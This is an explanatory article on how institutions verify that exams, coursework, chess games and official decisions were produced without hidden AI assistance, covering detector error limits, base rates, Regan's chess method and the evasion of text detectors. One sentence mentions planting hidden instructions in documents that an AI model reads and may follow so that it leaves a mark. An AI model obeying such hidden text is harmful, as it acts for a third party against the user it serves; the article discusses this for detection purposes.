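# Verifying that a decision or credential was produced without hidden AI assistance

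## What has to be verified, and what can count as evidence

People rely on exam results, academic titles, peer reviews, court rulings and insurance decisions partly because of who did the thinking behind them. An employer treats a degree as evidence that its holder can do certain things, and a litigant accepts a ruling because a judge weighed the case. For a long time the work itself was most of the proof, because anyone who handed in a competent essay on Kant had either written it or found another person who could. That inference no longer holds now that generative AI can produce text, code or images on request, and institutions have tried various ways to establish that the person named on a document did the work it implies. They are trying to rule out hidden AI assistance, which is AI use that a person conceals when the rules forbid it or require its disclosure.

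As of December 2026, the leading AI models write competent essays and legal drafts, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. A reader can no longer infer that a person produced a piece of work because it is polished or was difficult to do. England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, spoke with over 300 students and staff for its report *Making AI work for students* (2026). It concludes that university students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing any of the knowledge being tested.

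### Three claims

Suppose a university receives an essay with a student's name on it. Someone who vouches for it may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The least demanding claim is that a real and distinct person took part. A personhood credential supports only this claim. It digitally proves that its holder is such a person without revealing their identity, but the holder can still paste in a chatbot's answer.

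The claim that this person produced the work depends on what counts as producing it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes some cases: a writer who drafts alone and has a model correct the grammar, another who accepts a model's outline but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. Ideas, structure, wording and revision can each come from a different source, and reasonable policies can differ on which of these the person must supply. Nobody can verify the claim until someone has specified which ones matter.

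The last claim is that the person exercised their own judgement and answers for the result. This can be true even when AI helped produce the work. Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, reports using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro to propose structures for an article, suggest literature and generate parts of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, corrected the mathematics, rewrote most sections and takes full responsibility for the text. The claim can also be false when the person wrote every word, as when a peer reviewer gets a verdict from a model and then types a report defending it. An official who approves a machine's recommendation without examining it (rubber-stamping) still answers for the decision despite having exercised no judgement.

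### A credential and a decision need different proof

A credential is evidence of ability. Employers and patients care whether the holder can do the work, so how any one essay was written matters only as evidence of that. If the evidence is doubtful, the university can disregard the essay and test the student again.

A decision is an exercise of authority that the law or an institution has given to a particular person, so verification has to show that this person considered this case. A later test can't establish that. Examining a judge on contract law would show only that the judge could have decided the dispute. But help that would void an exam may be proper in a decision, as when clerks assist judges or civil servants assist ministers.

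Long before AI, courts had to decide where such help must stop. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed for livestock market agencies. The court held that such an order is invalid if an assistant heard and considered the evidence and the Secretary did not. It left open whether the Secretary could delegate the duty, but said that an assistant given the duty would also have to make the order. The Secretary's own account of the procedure was not conclusive, and the agencies were entitled to prove what had happened. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the court held the order invalid because the agencies had not received the full hearing that the statute required.

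A more recent Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, shows what counts as evidence of judgement when a machine has produced the document. A tax officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the resulting letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. Mr Pintarich borrowed money and paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest. The majority in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the debt. They still held that nobody had decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it, and the officer had never considered the waiver. One judge dissented. The majority conceded that the outcome might look unfair but thought the situation unlikely to arise often. Huggins (2018), in *Automated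 Processes and Administrative Law*, treats that assumption as less safe and writes that the case raises the question of whether the traditional doctrines still fit the digital age.

The officer's testimony revealed that the officer had not considered the waiver, and file notes and later conduct supported that testimony. The text of the letter suggested the opposite. If the officer had claimed to have considered the waiver, the court would have had much less evidence that this had not happened.

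### Permitted, disclosed and hidden assistance

Whether assistance is hidden depends on the rules and on what the person reports, not on how much the AI did. Assistance is permitted if the rules allow it, and disclosed if the person reports it, whether or not it was permitted. For example, if a student runs an essay through a grammar tool and doesn't report it, the assistance is hidden if the course requires a declaration, but not if the course allows such tools without one.

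Any estimate of how common hidden AI assistance is depends on which uses count. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. Of these, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, 25% had edited AI-generated text into it, and 12% had inserted such text directly. Much of the use behind the 94% figure is asking a chatbot to explain a concept, and some universities encourage or require AI use. The students also disagreed about what is acceptable, with 23% approving of editing AI text into assessed work and 15% approving of inserting it directly.

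Rules alone do little to verify that work was done without hidden AI assistance. The Office for Students found that students are often unclear about what their institution permits, and that universities usually cannot establish conclusively whether a student followed the policy. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, reports that students are anxious about declaring their own AI use while suspecting that their peers benefit illicitly. A disclosure rule that nobody can check puts the people who obey it at a disadvantage.

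Corbin, Dawson and Liu, in *Talk is cheap*, object to "traffic light" schemes, which tell students how much AI each task allows, because they communicate rules without changing the assessment. The paper calls these discursive changes, which, in the definition that Duke Kunshan University quotes, depend entirely on students' awareness, understanding and voluntary compliance. The alternative is a structural change, which alters the task itself. The University of Bath's "two lane model", described by Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) in *Making AI work for students*, is largely a structural change. Every assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free environment or assumes from the start that students will use AI. Students in the open lane have little AI use to hide, but the task has to test something that AI can't simply supply.

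### The kinds of check

The cheapest check is to examine the finished work. An AI-text detector does this with software that judges from the text alone whether a model wrote it; a human marker does it by eye. Schnell gives the mathematical limit on both. Imagine two lotteries over all possible essays, one giving the probability P_H(x) that a human writes text x and the other the probability P_A(x) that an AI does. Let a perfect detector know both lotteries exactly, and let half of all essays come from each. Its best rule is to name whichever source makes the text more probable, and it is then wrong whenever the less probable source was the real one. Adding up those errors over all texts gives

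smallest possible average error = ½ × Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the lotteries lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text in common). If they overlap by a fifth, TV is 0.8 and even the perfect detector errs on 10% of essays. Better software can approach that floor but not go below it. Certainty would require that no human could ever have written the text in question. Real detectors also face a mixture of moving targets, because a schoolchild, a lawyer and a scientist writing in a second language do not draw from one lottery, and models change every few months.

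Detection may still be possible under the formula, because a longer text may carry more evidence and an institution can change what there is to observe. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into its output for later recognition, makes machine text easier to distinguish from human text. A hidden instruction, text in a document that people do not see but an AI model reads and may follow, can make the model leave a mark of its own. But even a sound match between text and machine is not enough to support an accusation. Schnell separates three steps: from resemblance to a kind of source, from there to what a particular person did, and from there to a broken rule. Each step needs additional evidence.

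A process record is a log of how a work was made, such as keystrokes, pauses and revisions. It gives the checker direct evidence of production in addition to the final text. Its value depends on how much of the process it covers, since a person can type out what another screen displays, and a valid digital signature does not make a record true or complete.

Controlling the conditions avoids much of this reconstruction. In a supervised exam, candidates work under observation with controlled tools, and the Office for Students considers secure assessments of this kind often the most effective. Candidates can still get around the controls. An expert in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) warns that a New Zealand case is "the tip of the iceberg" and that banning the glasses will not solve the problem. Even a secure exam can measure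 the wrong ability, and the provost in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) calls going analogue a poor test of students' skills.

An institution can also test the person again, as happened in a Brown University course. Unlike a detector, which analyzes a fixed text, an examiner can ask why the student chose an example, change an assumption, and base the next question on the answer. Schnell shows that, for the same number of questions, the best adaptive strategy never does worse than the best fixed questionnaire, because a fixed list is one of the strategies available. In an article for Stuff (2025), Corbin and colleagues use a live, assessed conversation about a student's coding choices as their example of structural change. Such a conversation measures what the student understands at the time. A student who had a model write the code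 and then studied it carefully may pass, which is tolerable for a credential but doesn't help decide whether the student broke a rule. Nerves and verbal fluency also affect the result.

All these checks try to find out what happened. The alternative is to hold the signer liable for the result, however it was produced. Schnell's article rests on this principle, and so does the embarrassment of two US federal judges who withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Liability works without detecting AI use, where someone can recognise a bad result and trace it to a signature, and it gives the signer a reason to read before signing. It does very little for credentials, because a bought-in essay misrepresents the ability of the person who submits it and may contain no error for anyone to find. For decisions, it makes the signer answerable but leaves them to choose whether to exercise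 their own judgement, at least until something goes visibly wrong.

### What a flag is worth

Many checks flag work as AI-assisted, and how likely a flag is to be correct depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of AI-assisted work that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest work that it flags. The base rate is the share of all checked work that was AI-assisted. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 1,000 essays.

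| | 10% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 8 |
| Honest essays | 900 | 990 |
| False flags | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 90% | about 45% |

Both columns use the same detector. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 80. Odds of 1 to 9 become 80 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 80 to 99. This is why a low false positive rate matters more to the accused than a high detection rate. In Schnell's worked example, the detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Its multiplier is only 19, so at a base rate of 1%, about 16% of its flags are right.

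Many disciplinary panels apply the preponderance standard, under which a charge must be more likely true than not. With the 80% detector, a flag alone meets that standard only if the base rate exceeds about 1.2%, and an instructor seldom knows the base rate. Survey figures don't supply it, because the 12% and 25% in the student poll count people who have ever done what the poll asked about, not essays, and the right figure depends on what the rule forbids. One institution quoted in ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* requires additional evidence of unauthorised use to meet the preponderance standard.

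The false positive rate also depends on the definition. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labeled honest essays simply "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Permitted help falls into this mixed category. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) points out that English-language learners may legitimately use AI for translation or polish, and that a detector's single score does not separate assisted prose from fully generated prose. The rate also depends on the unit of text being measured. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Turnitin gave a false positive rate of 4% for sentences, which is not a rate for essays.

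Small false-positive rates also add up over many essays. A student who honestly submits 40 essays to the 1% detector has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^40). Northern Illinois University calculates that if 2.235 million first-year US students each write ten honest essays, a 1% rate produces 223,500 false flags.

The 33% figure holds only if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person's style persists from one essay to the next. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same human-written academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. The worst detectors relied on how predictable each word was, and this method often mislabels academic prose by non-native writers. If errors cluster in this way, the average is still 0.4 false flags per 40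 essays, but most students are never falsely flagged, while a few are flagged repeatedly because of how they ordinarily write.

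## Chess: comparing a player's moves with an engine's

Chess officials have good estimates of how well a player plays unaided and of which moves an engine would have suggested. This gives their check more evidence to use than any other that examines only the finished work. An essay marker seldom has a measurement of how well the author writes unaided, and can't know what a model would have produced for that author.

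The measurement of unaided ability is the Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with a player's results. A player rated Δ points above an opponent should score this share of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Under the Elo rating formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points. Chess cheats get help from an engine, a program that evaluates positions and picks moves. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) lists the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544, at a time when Magnus Carlsen was the only human rated above 2800. The formula predicts that Stockfish would take about 99% of the points from a 2800 player. Investigators can run the same program on the same positions to see roughly what advice a cheat would have received. A tournament also gives them a couple of hundred separate decisions to compare, whereas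 someone marking an essay has only one text.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, built the system that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) relies on. It is the only method approved in FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024).

### Screening, then the full test

The screening stage counts how often a player chose the engine's top-ranked move and measures how much value the player's other moves lost. It compares both with what is usual for the player's rating and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100, called the Raw Outlier Index. The scale is modelled on the number of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, so the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5.

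In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan gives the expected match rates behind the index, which range only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800. An honest elite player therefore agrees with the engine on about three moves in five, so a high match rate means little unless it is compared with the player's rating.

An index of 65 should occur by chance about once in 750 performances, so a very large event will produce one or two. An index of 70 should occur about once in 30,000. Even a higher index doesn't prove cheating, since in 2023 a player rated in the 1400s reached 75 and scored only 4 points out of 9. The screening also doesn't account for how hard the positions were, so someone whose opponents keep forcing obvious recaptures will match the engine often without any help. Regan therefore uses the index only to decide where arbiters should look and whether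 to run the full test, which takes hours of computing per game. That test most often shows that the positions were more clear-cut than usual, and a player with an index above 65 often drops back into the normal range.

The full test predicts how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. An engine first assigns every move a value in pawns. Write δ_i for the amount by which move i falls short of the best move, and p_1 for the probability that the player finds the best one. The probability of move i is then

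p_i = p_1^E, where E = exp((δ_i / s)^c),

and the probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1. The parameter s is sensitivity, and a lower value means that the player notices smaller differences between moves. The parameter c is consistency, and a higher value means fewer serious mistakes. A third parameter, ev, adjusts the prediction for positions in which several moves tie for best. The player's rating determines all three. The model contains no other knowledge of chess, apart from tracking how the engine's valuations change as it searches deeper.

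*Computer move?*, a review of the method by the economic consultancy Oxera, pairs a rating of 2700 with s of about 0.082 and c of about 0.515. Suppose a position offers three moves: the best one, one that is a tenth of a pawn worse, and one that is half a pawn worse. Leaving ev aside, the formula gives them probabilities of about 68%, 31% and 1%. Doubling s while keeping c the same describes a weaker player and changes the probabilities to about 61%, 34% and 5%. This player finds the best move nearly as often but makes the half-pawn mistake at least five times as often, which is a reason to measure the size of errors as well as how many moves match the engine's.

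The test sums the probabilities over all the positions a player faced and compares this expected total with the actual result in three ways. Move-Matching counts how often the player chose the engine's first choice. Equal-top-value also counts any move the engine rates exactly as highly, which matters in the 8–10% of positions with more than one best move. Average Scaled Difference measures how much value the player's moves lost. Each yields a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the actual and predicted results, and Regan combines the three z-scores into one.

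The arithmetic for Move-Matching is simple if every move is independent and has the same chance of a match. For a player rated a little above 2200, that chance is about 52%. Over 200 moves, the expected number of matches is 200 × 0.52 = 104, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 7.1. A player who matches 134 times is 30 above expectation, which gives a z-score of about 4.2.

Real moves are not independent, because a player who has found a plan often finds its next step too. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) corrects for this by lowering z-scores by 10–15%, which would reduce the z-score in the example to between 3.6 and 3.8. Regan sets the size of the correction by assembling artificial players from real games millions of times and checking that their scores follow the bell curve.

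### What score is enough

FIDE presumes that a player cheated if the player's z-score exceeds a threshold, and the player then has to prove innocence. When there is no other evidence, the threshold is 4.25 for online chess and 5.00 for over-the-board chess.

The online figure depends on how rare the score is among honest players and how common cheating is. By chance alone, a score of 4.25 occurs once in almost 100,000 performances. Regan estimates that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online players cheat. If 1 in 100 cheat, the odds that a player above the threshold cheated are roughly 1,000 to 1, which is the figure FIDE gives. FIDE places this near the top of the 99% to 99.9% confidence range needed to satisfy the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). That range is an interpretation of the court's usual standard, "comfortable satisfaction", because CAS has never specified a percentage.

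If 1 in 100 online players cheats, a score of 4 leaves odds of about 300 to 1 against fair play. Regan puts the rate of cheating over the board at only 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the same score there can leave odds of about 3 to 1. The over-the-board threshold is therefore 5.00, a score that chance produces once in almost 3.5 million performances. Players make about 100,000 appearances a year in notable events, so chance should produce a score that high about once in 35 years.

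These odds depend on two assumptions that can be challenged. One is that nearly every cheat would score above the threshold. If only one in ten does, the odds of 1,000 to 1 fall to about 100 to 1, by the same arithmetic as for an essay detector. Regan answers that a less sensitive test also gives fewer high scores to brilliant honest players, so the ratio still holds. That seems right for a test that lowers everyone's scores, but it doesn't apply to one that misses cheats because they cheat sparingly.

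The other assumption is that honest players' results follow the bell curve far out into its tail. Oxera cites an analysis by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015) of 120,000 games played before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. Regan's approach would have marked at least 92 players in those games as suspicious. Some of the risk of flagging honest players comes from judging single games, because a top player can match the engine on every move of one game without help. Regan typically wants at least four games.

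When there is other evidence of cheating, FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.50 or more as support. Chance produces such a score once in 161 performances, so it would be worthless alone. Regan explains the lower threshold by noting that very few honest players carry a phone during a game, and those who do would almost never also score 2.50 or more by chance. The other evidence has to be related to cheating. Green sneakers are also rare, but an investigator who looked for unrelated oddities like that would always find one.

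A heavy sweater in hot June weather is harder to classify. In one case, a player wearing one had scored 3.29, roughly a 1-in-2,000 result. If ten players a year dress like that, an honest one should score that high by chance about once every 200 years. If officials watch for ten such signs, the same coincidence should occur about once every 20 years. Further games and a sharper model later raised this player's score above 6.

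Online platforms can also use data on clicks, timing and switches between windows. If these data give a z-score of 3.5 and the moves independently give another 3.5, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5) / √2, or about 4.95.

### The Niemann dispute

The best-known test of the method came in September 2022, when Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and insinuated in a post that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating online at 12 and at 16 but denied doing so since. The organisers tightened security and found nothing on him.

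They also asked Regan to analyse Niemann's recent play. He found it within the expected range for a player of that rating, though he did not treat this as an exoneration. On 4 October, Chess.com published a report alleging that Niemann had cheated in more than a hundred online games, citing Regan's support for some of them. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, and also cited Regan in his lawsuit. Regan complained that the lawsuit had "overstretched" his statements, because he largely endorsed the Chess.com report.

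The two findings are compatible because they concerned different games, and Chess.com could see things that a list of moves doesn't contain, such as whether a player kept leaving the game window. Neither finding showed how Niemann had beaten Carlsen. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in June 2023, and the parties settled in August. Chess.com restored Niemann's account, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in the St. Louis game.

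Statistical analysis of one game could hardly have produced such evidence. Regan's analysis gave a normal result, which was a reason not to accuse Niemann, but it would probably have given the same result if Niemann had received help with a single move.

### One or two moves a game

A strong player doesn't need an engine for most moves. Oxera notes that a top-level game may contain only one or two moments when the player struggles to judge the options, and an engine's help at those moments may decide the game.

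Suppose such a player normally matches the engine on 60% of moves and plays 200 moves over nine games. The expected number of matches is 120, with a standard deviation of about 6.9. If the player consults an engine twice a game, always in positions where they would have found its move only one time in five, the 18 consultations add about 14 matches. That raises the z-score by about 2.1, which isn't enough even to support other evidence. Consulting the engine once a game raises the z-score by about 1.0, and three times a game by about 3.1. Regan told Time that he could usually catch someone who cheated three times a game over nine games, but that someone who did it once or twice could gain an advantage unnoticed. A careful cheat can reduce the signal further by playing the engine's second or third choice. Grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said he knew of a cheat whom the system had missed, and Regan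 conceded that the test "is not so sensitive".

Regan also expects to detect any pattern given enough games. In the example, four times as many games would double the z-score to about 4.2. But longer samples also increase the effect of errors in the baseline. If a rating is 130 points too low, the expected match rate is too low by about two percentage points, which adds only about 0.6 to an honest player's z-score over 200 moves but more than 3 over 300 games. Young players improve faster than their ratings rise, and during the pandemic they kept training while official ratings did not change. Regan has had to estimate their true strength with a formula that credits most teenagers with 15 points a month. His method is therefore least effective at detecting a strong player who cheats rarely, and its results need the most care when the player is a gifted teenager.

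In physical screening, by contrast, a phone is equally incriminating however many moves its owner used it for. FIDE makes it an offence to bring a phone, smart glasses or certain other devices into the playing hall, or to refuse a search, so officials can punish the breach without proving that any move came from an engine. Finding a device also makes the 2.50 threshold apply. Searches can miss coded signals from accomplices, one of whom stood behind different chairs to indicate squares on the board. Online, organisers can require cameras, microphones and shared screens, but under FIDE's rules a lost connection or a missing camera does not by itself imply cheating.

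### Accusations from informal statistics

Regan's thresholds limit how often FIDE accuses honest players, but people can post accusations online without meeting them. From 2023, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, published statistics about players in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz event. The FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik* (2026) records the complaints against him and his defence. In May 2024 he listed twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". He wrote repeatedly about two grandmasters, the American Daniel Naroditsky and the Czech David Navara.

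According to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, Kramnik relied mainly on winning streaks, game accuracy and performance ratings. Streaks are easy to misread. A player who wins 80% of games has only about a 1% chance of winning any particular 20 in a row, but over 2,000 games should produce four or five streaks at least that long. Picking out one of those streaks afterwards and calculating its odds makes an expected result look very unlikely. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks normal. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games, or in those of Hikaru Nakamura, another of Kramnik's targets.

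Navara described panic attacks, trouble sleeping and acute suicidal thoughts, and his rapid rating fell by 68 points. Friends of Naroditsky said he became obsessed with proving his innocence. In his last livestream, he said that whenever he did well, people now assumed "the worst of intentions". He died in October 2025, aged 29. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) reports that the toxicology findings attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat after an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission said it was not implying that the accusations caused his death.

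A player accused on the basis of an informal statistic has no good way to answer. The statistic has no known false positive rate, so the player can't show that the result is ordinary without redoing the accuser's analysis properly. FIDE's procedure at least gives the accused a defined test, a threshold and confidentiality during the investigation.

FIDE's management filed a complaint against Kramnik in November 2025, and the ethics commission ruled in July 2026. According to FIDE's summary, the commission found him responsible for bullying, psychological abuse and unjustified public accusations, among other breaches, and dismissed several other charges. It banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine.

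Kramnik argued that publishing accurate figures is not an accusation, that he had offered his analysis for independent review, and that FIDE had ignored him. The ethics commission did not rule on whether his method works, because he had not fully disclosed it. It objected to his naming players in public before any institution had verified the suspicion. FIDE's rules still let a player report a suspicion privately to an arbiter. Kramnik appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport set the hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also seeking about $675,000 in damages from FIDE in a Lausanne court.

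### A contest without a baseline

Programming contests have the same problem, but there is far less to measure. The University of Waterloo runs the Canadian Computing Competition, in which school students write short programs to solve set problems. In 2025 its organisers declined to publish official results, saying that many students had submitted code they had not written themselves and that a ranking would not be fair or accurate. The code was suspected to have come largely from AI.

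Most entrants in such a contest have no long record of rated results to predict their performance from, and each submits only a few programs, whereas a chess player's games supply hundreds of moves. There is also no fixed reference to compare a program with, because a student could have used any of several models, and each can write a different program every time. Similarity between two submissions doesn't prove cheating either, since honest students may write nearly the same short solution. The organisers could tell that cheating was widespread but could not reliably rank the honest students, who lost their official results along with everyone else.

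## University coursework: human markers and AI-text detectors

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading tested whether their colleagues would notice AI-written exam answers (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). They created accounts for 33 invented students and submitted 63 scripts in five undergraduate psychology modules, where real students submitted 1,134. Students took these exams at home, with access to books and the internet. Three modules required four short answers within two and a half hours, and the other two allowed eight hours for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers put each question into a standard prompt for GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and did not edit the wording of its answers. The markers did not know about the experiment, but they had guidance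 on spotting misconduct, which mentioned answers that seem too good to be true and citations that don't match the claims they support.

Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts, which left 94% undetected, and only two of the four flags mentioned AI. On average, the AI scripts earned marks just over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts. They did worse only in the final-year module, which had just three AI scripts.

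With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. The false positive rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many of the real students had used AI too. Marking was anonymous, so markers couldn't compare a script with the same student's earlier work. Timed home exams also differ from coursework, which gives students weeks to rework what a model produces. Scarfe and colleagues think their 6% probably overstates how often markers catch real cheats, who would at least edit the text. The exam system had no AI-text detector, so we can't tell from this study whether software would have done better.

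### How detectors judge a text

One method is to measure how predictable the text is. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is. After "the cat sat on the", for example, it gives "mat" a much higher probability than "neutrino". A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text and take the average:

average surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

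Here n is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that models work with. A low average means the text is easy for a model to predict, and the detector flags any text below a chosen threshold. DetectGPT, a refinement, makes many small changes to the passage and checks whether they lower its probability, since a model's own wording tends to be more probable than close variants of it. These methods need no training examples. But as Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, and a university often can't know which model that was. They can also flag human work, because some people write predictably.

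The other method is to train a classifier. Developers collect labeled human and AI texts and adjust a neural network until it separates the two groups. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained each classifier on 3,164 human-written abstracts and the same number of AI rewrites. A classifier can learn vocabulary habits that nobody thought to list, but only from the writers and models in its examples. Pangram, a commercial detector, splits a text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a label.

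Human markers and AI-text detectors both produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to flag the work. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI text.

### A mathematical limit and the reply to it

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can manage this trade-off. It concerns the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The limit depends on TV, the total variation distance used in Schnell's formula, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the human and AI sources give to any one set of texts. For every detector,

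AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.5, the maximum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

The formula follows from the fact that the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. This simpler bound is more useful for judging accusations. At a TV of 0.5, the formula allows an AUROC as high as 0.875, but a detector that flags 1% of honest essays can catch at most 51% of AI essays. Catching 90% of them at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

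Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector rarely has to judge from a single short sample. Suppose AI and human sentences differ only in one feature of style, which occurs in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is only 0.1, so no detector can do much better than guess. But a detector that counts the feature over 100 independent sentences can catch about 38% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones. With 400 sentences, it can catch about 95% at the same false-positive rate. In general, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number needed.

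This reply is correct, but it helps a university less than it would help someone investigating a social media account with thousands of posts, the paper's own example. Sentences in an essay share a topic and an author, so each adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. A student may also write half the sentences and generate the rest, or cheat on one essay and not the next. Extra text also only helps the detector distinguish between the two sources it has modelled. If a student's natural style is closer to the AI examples than to the human ones, a longer essay will make the detector more confident in the wrong answer.

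The limit does not determine the value of TV for today's models. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, and support this with two experiments. In one, small networks learned to imitate artificial three-token sequences. The other compared different sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after reducing its vocabulary to five categories. Larger models came closer to the original text in both, but neither experiment is strong evidence about a 2026 chatbot, which its maker has trained to give helpful answers and not simply to imitate human prose.

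Later results suggest that the distance can still be large. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifier typically caught 99.9% of a model's rewrites, with a false positive rate of about 1%, when it had been trained on other rewrites by the same model. Since the gap between these rates can't exceed TV, TV must have been about 0.99 for those abstracts and rewrites. The models' wording was therefore easy to distinguish from the original abstracts', at least for a detector trained on the right model.

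### Unedited and reworded text

Commercial detectors do well on text that comes straight from a model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, including research abstracts, news articles and Reddit posts, and neither detector flagged any. Both flagged every unedited text from the recent models in the test. Zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 1.5%, so this result alone wouldn't justify an accusation.

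*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* shows how much depends on what happens to the text afterwards. Its researchers took 306 abstracts published in 2013–15, had a model produce several versions of each, and then ran those versions through commercial rewording software. The two detectors flagged the following shares:

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
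| Original abstract, polished by a model | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract, written by a model from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All the model's versions, after rewording software | 1.5% | 4% |

The detector is therefore much more likely to flag a student who asks a model to polish their own draft than one who generates the whole text and runs it through rewording software. The prompt in this test asked for better prose and at least some changes, so the polishing went beyond correcting grammar. Some universities would forbid such polishing and others would allow it, but the detector gives a similar result in both cases.

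Sadasivan and colleagues had found similar drops with older detectors. Rewording cut the detection rate of an OpenAI classifier from 100% to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%. For detectors that measure how predictable a text is, the AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the reworded AI text as more human than text written by people.

Rewording doesn't defeat every detector, however. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors on text reworded by a model. They could often still recognise the text if the original was AI-written, but they failed if it was human-written, and on some tasks they did no better than chance. Human text reworded by a model is also the hardest kind for a university to judge, because the ideas may be entirely the student's own.

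### When a new model arrives

Detectors can also miss text from models newer than those they were trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS, all published before ChatGPT, and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They trained classifiers on each company's earlier versions and tested them on the next one, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the classifier caught at least 85% of rewrites. It caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although a classifier of the same kind had caught over 99% of the rewrites by Meta's previous version.

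Differences in vocabulary seem to explain most of this pattern. The more the word frequencies of two model versions differed, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other, and GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. Classifiers trained on the newest OpenAI models also failed on older output, catching almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

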